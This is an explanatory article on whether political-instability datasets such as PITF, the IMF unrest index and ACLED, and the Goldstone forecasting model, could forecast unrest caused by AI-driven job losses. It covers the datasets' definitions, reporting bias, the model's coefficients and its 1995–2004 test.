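# Can cross-national instability data forecast political unrest from AI labor displacement?

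## The question and the steps from AI to unrest

Forecasting political instability means estimating how likely a country is to experience civil war, mass killing by the state, or the sudden collapse or loss of democratic rule. Political scientists have done this for decades, using statistical models that compare many countries over many years. Economists and other political scientists have studied how politics changes in places where imports or machines take away jobs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a reason to combine the two lines of research, because it may come to do much of the work that people now do for pay. The question is whether more people would then strike, riot or bring down governments, and whether anyone can estimate the change in advance.

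A useful answer would give the change in unrest to expect if AI displaces a given number of workers. Labor displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because a technology does the work. Unrest is collective protest, strikes or riots, whether or not they threaten the government.

### The warnings of 2026

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement titled "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They listed "large-scale job displacement" among the risks but did not estimate its size or mention unrest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, stressed that the statement was not a set of predictions. The article's title quotes one of the statement's organizers,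 whom Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) identifies as Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR.

According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the statement's organizers won broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague, and it had nearly 2,000 signatories within days. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

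Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, went further in an August essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). He wanted more time to prepare for a coming period of "social, political, and economic upheaval", a phrase Pringle (2026) quoted in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*. But upheaval could range from a lost election to a civil war, and Gates gave no probability for any of these outcomes. He came closest to giving one in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), where he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. That judgment was about AI's harms and benefits as a whole, including crime, bioweapons and children's development as well as jobs.

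In January, Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, had already warned at Davos that rushed AI layoffs without safeguards could set off "civil unrest" (Fore, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*). The wording in HCAMag's *'Civil unrest'* is blunter: "You will have civil unrest. So, phase it in." The warning links a condition to a consequence, but it gives no threshold for the layoffs, no date, no definition of unrest and no probability, so no later event could show Dimon to have been wrong.

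### The steps

Six things have to happen for AI to destabilize a country through the labor market. AI systems must become capable of the work. Firms must adopt them. Workers must lose jobs, hours or openings as a result. Those workers, or others watching them, must suffer hardship or fear it. Enough of them must respond politically, and their response must grow until it threatens the government or the constitution. Any of these steps can fail, so confidence that AI will become capable of the work does not justify equal confidence that unrest will follow.

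*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how experts think about the early steps. The researchers described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including everything that freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers do. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to either rapid progress or the "moderate" level below it. (The survey closed in February 2026, and the figure would probably be higher now.) Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, since regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting AI into existing work could limit its use.

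Competition may shorten that delay. In the extracts published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), Gates describes how one company adopts AI and robots and uses the savings to cut its prices, which forces its rivals to follow, while start-ups replace established firms that hold out. This is a plausible account of why adoption could speed up once it begins, but it includes no estimate of how fast.

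AI adoption is hard to measure. Most research on AI and jobs uses some index of exposure, which estimates how much of a job's work AI could affect, not how many jobs have been lost. Lichtenberg describes a comparison of five such indices by Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Two of them draw on how people use AI assistants. The other three draw on experts' judgments of what AI could replace, on ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and on job postings that mention AI skills. Slok found that the theoretical measures run higher than those based on real use, because they ignore whether anyone has adopted the technology or whether it is worth the cost. The five indices differ most on the jobs most often called at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A forecaster who starts from exposure could therefore get a different answer by changing the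 index, even before considering politics.

Displacement can happen without layoffs, through reduced hiring. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement but an AI employment gap of 19% for young workers. If the loss comes mainly from reduced hiring, people may experience it quite differently from a factory closure. Several hundred workers laid off in a closure share a date, an employer to blame and often a union, while graduates whose applications go unanswered have none of these.

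Whether displacement leads to hardship depends a good deal on governments. A worker with savings, generous benefits and a new job within two months may suffer little. Karger and colleagues found that 71.8% of economists supported retraining aimed at workers affected by AI, while 37.4% supported a universal basic income and only 13.7% a job guarantee. The general public was more favorable to the broad measures. Any forecast of unrest is therefore also an implicit forecast of policy. Fear complicates the forecast because it can precede job losses. An accountant who still has a job can vote or march because they expect to lose it.

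The remaining steps are political, and hardship alone explains little about them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI and existential risk, cites three conditions that researchers have long used to explain protest: political opportunity (an opening in which acting might succeed), mobilization (the organization to act together) and framing (a shared story about who is to blame). Displaced workers could blame AI companies, but also their employers, immigrants, foreign competitors or the government, and each story leads to a different kind of politics. According to the paper, current protests against AI are too small to halt its spread, though they may grow if they combine with other grievances such as surveillance or censorship.

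Public arguments tend to omit these conditions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one chain, automation leads to workers whom capitalism "abandons", who then lose their stake in the system, which leads to revolution or authoritarian control. Only one speaker made that argument. Five argued more modestly that disruption will outpace the institutions meant to cope with it, leading to economic shocks and a need for new policy.

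### Four political responses

People who lose work, or fear losing it, can respond politically in at least four ways: they can vote for challengers, including populist parties that set "the people" against established elites; protest or strike; turn to violence; or stop voting and taking part in politics altogether. Researchers have studied these responses separately. *What is Work For?* (2026), a paper on labor and politics under AI, cites research on two subjects that need different data: whether the "losers of automation" vote for the radical right, and how political participation compares between employed and unemployed young people in Geneva.

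There is little reason to assume that the four responses form a scale from mild to violent, or that a rise in populist voting is an early sign of riots. Voting takes an hour and carries no risk in a democracy, while rioters need a crowd and can be arrested or injured. Only people with jobs can strike, and a strike works by withholding labor that the employer wants, so workers whom a firm is already trying to replace have less bargaining power. The responses may also substitute for one another. Voters with a challenger they believe in may feel less need to take to the streets, and people without one may feel more.

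Withdrawal can even look like a gain for challengers. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a town and 200 of them choose a populist party, a share of 20%. If the local plant then automates and 100 supporters of the older parties stop voting, the populists' share rises to 22% (200 of 900 votes), although they have won no new voters. Someone who looked only at vote shares would mistake resignation for anger. Some of the harm may never reach politics. Gates, for example, mentions research that connects factory closures with deaths from opioid overdoses in parts of the United States.

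Voting can still contribute to instability without riots, because a challenger who wins a fair election may go on to dismantle democratic rule. Evidence about why people voted for the challenger is not enough to show whether this will happen, since it depends on what the leader does in office.

### What a forecast has to get right

Instability is rare, so the base rate for forecasting it is low. The standard unit is the country-year, one country observed in one year. If a new episode of instability begins in 120 of 6,000 country-years (150 countries over 40 years), the base rate is 2%. A forecaster who knew nothing about a particular country could start from 2% and do fairly well.

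That count includes only onsets, meaning the first year of a new episode in a country that was stable before. A civil war that lasts from 2001 to 2008 is one onset, in 2001. Counting all eight years would make a model look better than it is, because it is easy to predict in 2005 that a war already under way will continue.

A model can also look good because its builders already knew which crises had happened. With enough variables, a statistician can match nearly every past crisis, partly by fitting coincidences. An out-of-sample test guards against this by checking the model on cases its builders did not use. For instance, they might fit it to events up to 2010 and then see how well it identifies the onsets of 2011 to 2020.

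Even a model that passes may raise mostly false alarms. At the 2% base rate, 20 of every 1,000 country-years contain an onset. Suppose the model flags 16 of those 20 and correctly clears 80% of the 980 quiet ones. It is then 80% accurate, but it also flags 196 quiet country-years, so only 16 of its 212 alarms come before an onset. Its precision, the share of alarms followed by an onset, is under 8%. A government deciding whether to act on a warning would need this number most, and could not learn it from the accuracy figure alone.

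A model can forecast unrest without identifying its causes. A predictor is anything that helps to guess an outcome, while a cause is something that would change the outcome if it changed. New pawnshops might predict riots in a town because layoffs bring both, but closing the pawnshops would not prevent the riots. Such a predictor is good enough for an early-warning system, but it can't be used to work out what AI displacement would do, because that question is about the effect of one particular change.

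The last distinction is between an unconditional forecast, which gives the overall chance of an outcome, and a conditional forecast, which gives its chance if a stated condition comes about. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of mass displacement in a country at 30%, and the chance of an onset at 6% with displacement and 2% without it. The 6% and the 2% are conditional forecasts. Weighting them by the chance of each condition gives an unconditional forecast of 3.2% (0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2%). The gap of four percentage points between the conditional forecasts may partly or wholly reflect causes other than displacement. For example, the forecaster may have had in mind a recession that both pushes firms to automate and causes unrest.

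Karger and colleagues show how much the condition can matter. They collected both kinds of forecast from 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with a strong track record, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. Without a condition, the median respondent in each group expected only small declines in the share of adults working or looking for work, in line with demographic change. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, experts expected that share to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed roughly half the drop, about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. They disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. Knowing exactly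 how AI will progress would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. The forecasts also cover only economic outcomes, not unrest.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to politics. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public how likely top-ten economies were to backslide into authoritarianism, and it tied many of that round's questions to scenarios of AI progress. But AI progress is not the same condition as job displacement, and AI could weaken democracy through surveillance or disinformation without displacing any workers. Such panels also collect judgments, so a model would still need a measured relationship between job losses and unrest.

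### Two bodies of evidence

Researchers can look for that relationship in two places. The first is cross-national forecasting models, which predict actual instability and can be tested on later events, but mostly identify which countries are at risk without establishing why. The second is causal studies of past shocks, chiefly trade with China, industrial robots and earlier machines. These studies try to isolate the effect of lost work by comparing places that a shock hit hard with similar places that it hit lightly. In China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu draws on this kind of history to warn that AI would be very costly for people's livelihoods if it did what robots did to manufacturing, but in less time.

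Each body of work seems to supply what the other lacks, but it is hard to put the causal studies' estimates of displacement's effect into a forecasting model because the two seldom measure the same thing. Suppose a causal study finds that job losses added two points to a populist party's vote in the hardest-hit regions of one country. There is no obvious way to use that number in a model that predicts whether a civil war will begin or a democracy will fall in a whole country in a given year.

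## What the datasets count as unrest

A model can only forecast the kind of event in its dataset, and the main cross-national datasets define events very differently. One covers only civil wars, mass killings and the loss or collapse of government, while another includes any public gathering of three or more people for a shared cause. A forecast that "unrest will rise by 10%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the dataset.

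### Civil wars, regime changes and mass killing

The Political Instability Task Force (PITF), a CIA-funded research group, built the dataset behind the best-known forecasting model. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a version that covers three kinds of event in every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003.

To count as a civil war, a conflict involving the state's forces must cause at least 1,000 deaths in total, at a rate of at least 100 a year. The *PITF* codebook (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) also requires each side to mobilize at least 1,000 people. Deaths from riots and from government repression of protest count, so a protest movement can qualify if enough people die. The Iranian revolution of 1979 qualifies, but most of the movements that brought down communist governments in Eastern Europe in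 1989 and 1990 do not, because neither side used much violence.

An "adverse regime change" is usually a sudden loss of democratic rule. The task force measures it on the Polity scale, a 21-point scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), and counts a fall of six or more points within three years. A country that drops from +10 to +5 stays out of the dataset, as does one that loses one point a year for a decade. About a third of the cases are collapses of central authority, which count without such a fall. In these cases, a revolution replaces the whole system of government, a state breaks up against its leaders' will, or a government loses the ability to run at least half the country. Marshall and colleagues consider Polity scores accurate to within two points, so they judge each case within two points of the threshold individually. About 15% of cases need this review.

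The third kind is mass killing by the state or with its consent, aimed at an ethnic or religious group (genocide) or at political opponents (politicide). The killing must last at least six months to count, but there is no minimum death toll.

These events often occur together, so the task force treats those that overlap or follow one another within five years as a single episode. Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 such episodes in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9%. About half (71) combined several kinds of event, 44 were regime changes alone, and 25 were civil wars alone. More than a third took place in sub-Saharan Africa. The Center for Systemic Peace's public version of the data ends in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

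Rich democracies hardly appear. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* gives a short description of each episode, and the clearest candidates are these:

- **France, June 1958.** A new constitution created the Fifth Republic and gave the president extraordinary powers over parliament.
- **Greece, April 1967.** The king and the prime minister fought over control of the military, which led to social unrest and then a right-wing coup. (Greece was much poorer than France at the time.)
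- **United Kingdom, January 1971 to October 1982.** The Irish Republican Army fought British forces and Protestant militants over Northern Ireland.

One could add Israel, where a Palestinian uprising began in December 1987. The United States, Canada, Japan, Italy and Australia have no episodes in the list up to 2003. None of the three episodes described above began with people losing their jobs.

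The PITF dataset excludes two major episodes of labor unrest because neither came close to 1,000 deaths or the end of democratic rule. In May 1968, millions of French workers went on strike and the government nearly fell. In 1984 and 1985, British miners struck for a year against pit closures, which is about as close as a rich country has come to mass unrest over lost jobs. If AI layoffs set off the largest strikes in a generation, the country would probably still count as stable under PITF's rules.

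### From newspaper articles to events

The Reported Social Unrest Index, designed by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), has a much lower threshold. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The researchers search a news archive for articles from major English-language newspapers and broadcasters in the United States, Britain and Canada. An article counts if it names the country and contains a word beginning with "protest" or "riot", the word "revolution", or "civil" or "domestic" close to "unrest". It must also have at least 100 words, and the archive must have tagged it with that country and with domestic politics or civil unrest. To avoid false matches, the researchers exclude articles with words such as "protestant", "anniversary", "war" and "movie".

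They then divide the number of matching articles in a month by the average monthly number of all articles in these outlets over the previous year, and rescale the result so that each country's long-run average is 100. A value of 500 means five times the country's usual share of coverage. A country at 500 does not necessarily have more unrest than one at 300, because foreign newspapers write far more about some places than others.

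To turn this index into a list of events, Barrett and colleagues look for months that pass three tests:

1. The index is higher than in the month before and the month after.
2. It is exceptional for that country: either in the top 2% of all its months, or at least four standard deviations above its average (over the whole period or the past 20 years).
3. The number of unrest articles is more than a tenth of the average monthly number of articles about the country over the previous year.

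Suppose these outlets normally publish 400 articles a month about a country, and they publish 45 articles about unrest there in March, 90 in April and 60 in May. Only April is a peak. Its 90 articles are 22.5% of the normal monthly total, which easily passes the third test. If April is also exceptional by the country's own standards, the dataset records one event for the three months of protest.

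The original data ran for 425 months, so the top 2% in the second test is eight or nine months per country, whether protest there is common or rare. In Thailand, mass protests and a military coup in 2006 do not count as events, because the crises that followed between 2008 and 2014 received much more coverage. This complicates testing a forecast, because a later crisis can change whether an earlier one counts as an event.

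The procedure produced about 680 candidate events. The researchers read the articles behind each and found that 99 were not real cases of unrest in that country at that time. The most common mistake was assigning unrest to the wrong country. When Greeks protested over the name of North Macedonia in January 2019, for example, the search assigned the protests to North Macedonia. Other articles recalled old unrest, or matched because Iranian institutions had "revolution" in their names. Such mistakes are fairly easy to catch. Missed events are harder to find, although the list agrees closely with published histories of the Arab uprisings and of the crises in Thailand and Venezuela. The index covers about 130 countries from 1985, and *Reported Social Unrest Index* (Barrett, 2024) extended it to July 2024.

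### Counting demonstrations

The Cross-National Time-Series archive goes back further than the other sources. As Barrett and colleagues described it in 2020, it has yearly figures for about 200 countries since 1815, including the number of riots and of anti-government demonstrations. Economists have used it widely to study long-run questions. But it is published at least a year late, and it records so few events per country that one more or less can change how much unrest a country appears to have had. Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to match increases in its figures to actual events.

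ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a nonprofit monitoring organization, collects far more detail. Its researchers read sources in over 75 languages and publish new data every week. According to ACLED's codebook, a protest is a nonviolent, in-person public demonstration by three or more people, and a riot is an event in which three or more people fight, throw rocks, destroy property or commit similar acts. Each entry includes the date, place, groups involved and a short description.

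Each record covers one event in one place on one day. A march of 100,000 people through Paris counts as one event, while ten small gatherings outside ten town halls count as ten. A count of events therefore shows how widespread and frequent demonstrations are, but gives little indication of how many people took part. If a peaceful march turns violent, ACLED records it as a single riot.

ACLED's main weakness for this subject is its short history in rich countries. Its coverage starts in 1997 for African countries such as Angola and Chad, but only in January 2020 for Britain, Spain, Sweden and most of Western Europe. That leaves under three years of data before the release of ChatGPT, and the pandemic disrupted most of that period, so researchers have little evidence of how much protest was normal before AI.

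### Yellow Vests and AI strikes

Two cases show how much the choice of dataset matters. The first is France's Yellow Vest movement, which began in November 2018 over a fuel tax, blocked roads across the country and led to riots in Paris. In the second, which is hypothetical, 50,000 call-center and bank workers in Britain strike for a week over their employers' plans to replace them with AI, and most of them stay at home.

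| Dataset | Yellow Vests | Strike against AI layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| PITF | No; France has no episode after 1958 | No |
| Reported Social Unrest Index | Probably, as one or a few monthly peaks | Only if newspapers call it a protest and cover it exceptionally heavily |
| Cross-National Time-Series | Yes, as demonstrations and riots | Possibly, if it is aimed at the government |
| ACLED | Only the last stage, from January 2020 | Only the rallies |

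The Yellow Vests were among the most serious unrest in a rich democracy in decades, but ACLED, the most detailed dataset, misses their peak. When ACLED (2021) announced that it covered all of Europe, it gave the Yellow Vests as an example of what users could study, but its data began more than a year after the movement did. The IMF index is the best of the four for a case like this. Barrett and Bae (2023) report in *Reported Social Unrest Index* that it picked up the French protests over pension reform in March 2023. But it can miss unrest that continues for a long time without a sharp peak. The Dutch farmers' long-running protests raised the index in July 2023, but Barrett notes that the rise was not quite large enough to count as an event.

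The datasets miss many strikes. ACLED excludes strikes unless a demonstration accompanies them, so it would not record 50,000 workers staying at home, but it would record three of them holding placards outside a bank. The IMF's search terms do not include "strike", and its search excludes articles containing the word "movie". An article using that word about the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors, which were partly intended to limit the use of AI, would have been excluded. The Cross-National Time-Series archive counts general strikes, but only if they involve at least 1,000 workers from more than one employer and target national policy or authority. A strike against a bank over its own layoffs would not qualify.

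This gap in the coverage of strikes is serious because a strike is one of the more likely responses from workers who fear losing their jobs. A forecaster who wants to include strikes would do better with national statistics on working days lost, although countries define and collect these differently.

### Reporting bias

All four datasets depend on someone having reported the event, and reporting is uneven. In the articles that Barrett and colleagues collected, the median country appeared 117 times a month, while a country near the bottom of the range appeared 24 times and one near the top about 800 times. The IMF index compares each country only with itself, which corrects for constant differences in coverage between countries but works less well when coverage changes over time. World events early in the data, such as the end of apartheid, produced smaller peaks than much less dramatic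 later events because foreign coverage had grown. Barrett and colleagues added the comparison with the past 20 years for this reason.

They also repeated the exercise for several Middle Eastern countries with other English-language sources and with French and Arabic ones, and got similar results. That is reassuring about major upheavals, which nearly every newspaper covers, but less so about a picket of 40 people outside an insurance office, which may get into the news only if the local paper still has a reporter to send. ACLED's local sources help with small events, but when a project adds sources, its count can rise even if the number of protests has not.

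Editors' interest in AI and jobs could make this reporting bias worse. They may cover small protests over AI job losses that they would have ignored if the cause had been ordinary cost cutting. Recorded protests about AI would then increase faster than actual ones. A partial check is to count only reports from a fixed set of outlets and see whether protests on other subjects also rose.

### Why no dataset records the cause

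None of these datasets has a reliable field for "caused by job loss" or "caused by technology". The Political Instability Task Force dataset records each event's country, dates, type and severity, along with a short description. A few descriptions mention work, citing labor unrest before El Salvador's fraudulent election of 1977 and Burkina Faso's coup of 1980, and high unemployment before Suriname's coup of 1980. But unemployment is one of six problems listed for Suriname, and coders had no rule for when to mention it, so its absence from another description does not show that unemployment was low. On civil wars, Marshall and colleagues write that "no attempt is made to identify the 'historical roots' of conflict".

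ACLED comes closer to identifying protests over lost jobs because it can list a labor group among the participants, but unions also march about pensions, wars and abortion. ACLED's written descriptions may mention a demand, so searching them for "AI" or "layoffs" would find some relevant protests. For the IMF index, Barrett and Bae sorted a year's events by hand into disputes over the constitution, protests against specific policies, and general disorder. Protests over lost jobs could fall into the second or third category, and neither would separate them from protests about fuel prices or police violence.

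Better coding would only partly solve this, because what protesters demand can differ from what caused them to protest. A man who loses his job to a chatbot may join a march against immigration, which a coder would correctly record as an anti-immigration protest. A student who has never had a job may carry a sign that says "Stop AI". The Yellow Vests' stated grievance was a fuel tax, but that doesn't explain why this tax set off a revolt when others had not. Newspaper reports can't show whether a protest would have happened without the displacement. Only causal studies can estimate that, and they need data on jobs from outside these datasets.

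## How the best-known instability model works

The model that Goldstone and colleagues built for PITF predicts which stable countries will become unstable two years later. It uses four facts about each country, none of which concerns jobs.

### Matching unstable countries with stable ones

Because onsets are so rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed the case-control method from medicine. Doctors studying a rare cancer would have to follow a huge number of healthy people to see a few cases, so they start with patients and compare them with similar people who don't have the disease. Goldstone and colleagues started with 117 onsets. For each one, they randomly chose three stable countries from the same region and year, which gave them 351 controls. They dropped the other 24 of their 141 episodes, many of them in newly independent countries, because they lacked reliable data from two years earlier.

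For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, the controls were three sub-Saharan countries that stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971. The researchers compared all four countries as they were in 1967. Without matching by region, they might have found little more than that Africa had more coups than Western Europe. They also drew three separate sets of controls, in case one set gave good results by chance, and the results barely changed.

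### The formula

The statistical method, conditional logistic regression, gives each country a score and then compares scores within each group of four. With the published coefficients, the score is:

score = 1.85 × (partial autocracy) + 3.61 × (partial democracy with factionalism) + 1.83 × (partial democracy without factionalism) + 0.98 × (full democracy) + 1.59 × (infant mortality) + 3.09 × (armed conflict in four or more neighboring states) + 0.66 × (state-led discrimination)

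Infant mortality is the logarithm of the country's rate relative to the world average that year. Every other term is 1 if the description fits and 0 if not, and a full autocracy scores 0 on all four regime terms. If exactly one country in a group has an onset, the chance that it is country A is:

e^(score of A) ÷ (sum of e^(score) for all four countries)

If four countries are alike except that one is a partial democracy with factionalism and the others are full autocracies, the model gives the first a weight of e^3.61, or about 37, and each of the others a weight of 1. The calculation assumes that one of the four will have an onset of instability, and the chance that it is the first country is 37 in 40, or about 92%. Because of that assumption, the 92% is not the country's overall chance of civil war.

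Anything that adds the same amount to all four scores cancels out of the formula. If a worldwide recession doubled the odds of an onset in every country in the same year, the method could not detect it, because each onset would still be compared with three controls in the same recession. The same would be true of an AI system that displaced workers across a whole region at once.

### The four predictors

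Regime type matters most in the model. Goldstone and colleagues sorted countries by how they choose their leader and how openly and regularly groups compete for power. Full autocracies, such as North Korea, have no real contest for leadership and repress opposition. Full democracies have free and fair elections and well-established competition, and the researchers gave all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as examples. Partial autocracies and partial democracies fall in between. Singapore, a partial autocracy, holds competitive elections but tightly controls participation. In partial democracies, voters choose the leader, but either the elections or the wider competition falls short of the standard for a full democracy.

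The researchers split partial democracies by whether they had factionalism, meaning polarized, uncompromising competition between blocs that pursue their narrow interests at the national level. Their examples of factionalism are Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup.

| Predictor | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16 |
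| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 17.8 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.67 | 0.7 to 10.2 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 | 2.9 to 14.9 |
| Conflict in four or more neighboring states | Fewer than four | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

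The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number a predictor multiplies those odds by. Other things equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times as high in a factional partial democracy as in a full autocracy. The odds ratio for full democracies, 2.67, is not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from somewhat lower odds than autocracies to ten times their odds, so the data do not show which of the two is more stable.

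The intervals are wide because the data include few onsets. For instance, only 11 onsets occurred in countries with conflict in four or more neighboring states.

To turn scores into predictions, the researchers chose a cutoff that made the model about equally accurate for unstable and stable countries. With that cutoff, the model correctly classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of controls.

### The test on 1995 to 2004

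Results from a sample in which a quarter of the cases are onsets are a poor guide to how often a warning would be right in practice. Goldstone and colleagues therefore tested how well an analyst using the model would have forecast instability from 1995 to 2004. They estimated the coefficients from data up to 1994 and ranked every eligible country for 1995 by its characteristics in 1993. They repeated this for each later year, updating the coefficients each time. They counted a country as flagged if it ranked in the riskiest fifth.

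| | Onset followed | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model predicted 18 of 21 onsets, or 86%, but only 18 of its 251 alarms, or about 7%, were correct. The base rate was 21 out of 1,246, or 1.7%, so the chance of an onset after an alarm was about four times the base rate. Without an alarm, the chance was 0.3%. The model was therefore much better at identifying countries that were safe than at identifying those about to become unstable. Predicting stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time, against 81% for the model, but would have missed every onset.

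The false alarms count less against the model than they seem to, because a country can stay fragile for years before instability begins. The researchers estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would have an onset of instability within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. These estimates could help someone decide where to send diplomats, but not predict what would happen in a particular year.

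Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, told policymakers that roughly 90% of countries in the riskiest tenth had a crisis within two years. That number comes from the matched samples, which were built so that one case in four was an onset. In the test on all countries, the riskiest tenth held about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, so the real figure was closer to 11%.

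There are two further reasons for caution. First, the test was only partly out-of-sample, because the researchers chose the four predictors after seeing data from nearly the whole period. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to them, and the model flagged three of those. It did worse in later years. Second, none of the 21 onsets was in a rich democracy. They ran from Armenia, Comoros and Belarus in 1995 to Iran, Yemen and Thailand in 2004. The test is good evidence that the model could separate Niger from its more stable neighbors, but it included no breakdown in a country like Canada or Germany.

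### A jobs shock in a rich democracy

If AI put a fifth of Canada's workers out of a job in 2027, none of the model's four inputs would change directly. Canada would still hold free elections, its infant mortality would still be low, its neighbors would still be at peace, and its government would not have begun discriminating against a minority. The model's forecast for 2029 would therefore be the same as if nobody had lost their job.

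The shock could affect the model's forecast only if it changed Canadian politics so much that coders reclassified the regime. Moving from full democracy to partial democracy with factionalism multiplies the odds of an onset by about 14 (36.9 ÷ 2.67). For regime changes alone, the multiplier is about 45, though that estimate is based on only 49 onsets. If Canada's risk had been 0.1% a year, a fourteenfold increase in the odds would raise it to about 1.4%.

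The model does not estimate how likely mass displacement is to make a country factional in the first place. That estimate has to come from another source, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If displacement raised the chance from 5% to 10%, the overall risk in this example would rise from about 0.16% to 0.23% a year. If it raised the chance to 50%, the risk would exceed 0.7%.

The United States is an example of such a reclassification. The Center for Systemic Peace's *United States*, a history of the country's Polity codes, dates the latest switch to factional competition to November 8, 2016, the day Donald Trump was first elected president. The Polity score fell only from +10 to +8, but by the model's definition the country was no longer a full democracy. According to the Center, the model then put the United States at "high risk of impending political instability".

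The better-known downgrade came later and did not affect the model. From November 3, 2020 to January 19, 2021, the Center scored the United States at +5, just below its threshold for a democracy, then raised it back to +8 when Joe Biden took office. The changes between 2019 and 2021 came only from the code for limits on the president's power, which the model's regime categories do not use. The American regime input therefore stayed where it had been since 2016, even after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The drop in the score was also too small to count as an onset, which requires a drop of six points within three years.

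The Center now counts an onset in the United States. It scored the country at 0 from January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, and called the eight-point fall an adverse regime change, although its history of the country still lists no PITF events. Under the weights in the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users’ Manual*, seven of the eight points come from a single judgment that the president no longer faced any regular limits. If coders had decided that Congress and the courts still imposed "substantial limitations", the score would have fallen three points and there would have been no onset. Whether the model's warning about the United States came true depends on that judgment, and the same organization coded both the warning sign and the outcome.

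The Center attributes American politics becoming factional in 2016 to smartphones and social media, a backlash among part of the white population after Barack Obama's presidency, and Trump's polarizing campaign. It does not list lost jobs as a cause, though factory closures may still have contributed to the election result.

The figure of 14 also needs care because it comes from comparing different countries, not from tracking one country as it changes. Some evidence suggests that the change itself is dangerous. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* (2010) examined anocracies, regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. It found that countries that had shifted from democracy to anocracy had a higher risk of civil war, and that the risk grew with the size of the shift.

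*Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (Marshall and Cole, 2023) counts only ten cases of factionalism in advanced or long-standing democracies since 1955. Seven led to instability, with regime changes in Cyprus, France, Venezuela and the Solomon Islands, and civil wars in India, Israel and Sri Lanka. Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States had avoided instability as of the end of 2021. Seven out of ten is a worrying share, but the countries are very different, and France's crisis in 1958 grew out of a colonial war in Algeria. It is therefore hard to use these cases to estimate the odds of instability in a rich country with many unemployed office workers.

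### The dispute over factionalism

The model relies heavily on the factionalism code, so it matters what coders look at when they assign it. *The effect of political regime on civil war* (Vreeland 2008) points out that an earlier Polity manual described factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and said that extreme cases could include civil war. If coders call a country factional partly because people are already fighting there, the link between factionalism and civil war is partly built into the coding. Earlier research had found anocracies especially prone to civil war, but when Vreeland removed the parts of the Polity score that include the factional code, that relationship disappeared.

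Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to the model. If factionalism were only a stand-in for violence, this should have sharply reduced its effect. But neither the odds ratios for regime type nor the model's accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that the danger comes from polarized relations among political elites under half-democratic institutions, not from violence as such.

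This answers the simplest version of the objection well but doesn't settle the matter. Yearly counts of riots and demonstrations are crude, and coders who read a country's history can pick up threats, intimidation and small clashes that the counts miss. The factionalism code could therefore still reflect some of that early violence after the researchers have controlled for the counts.

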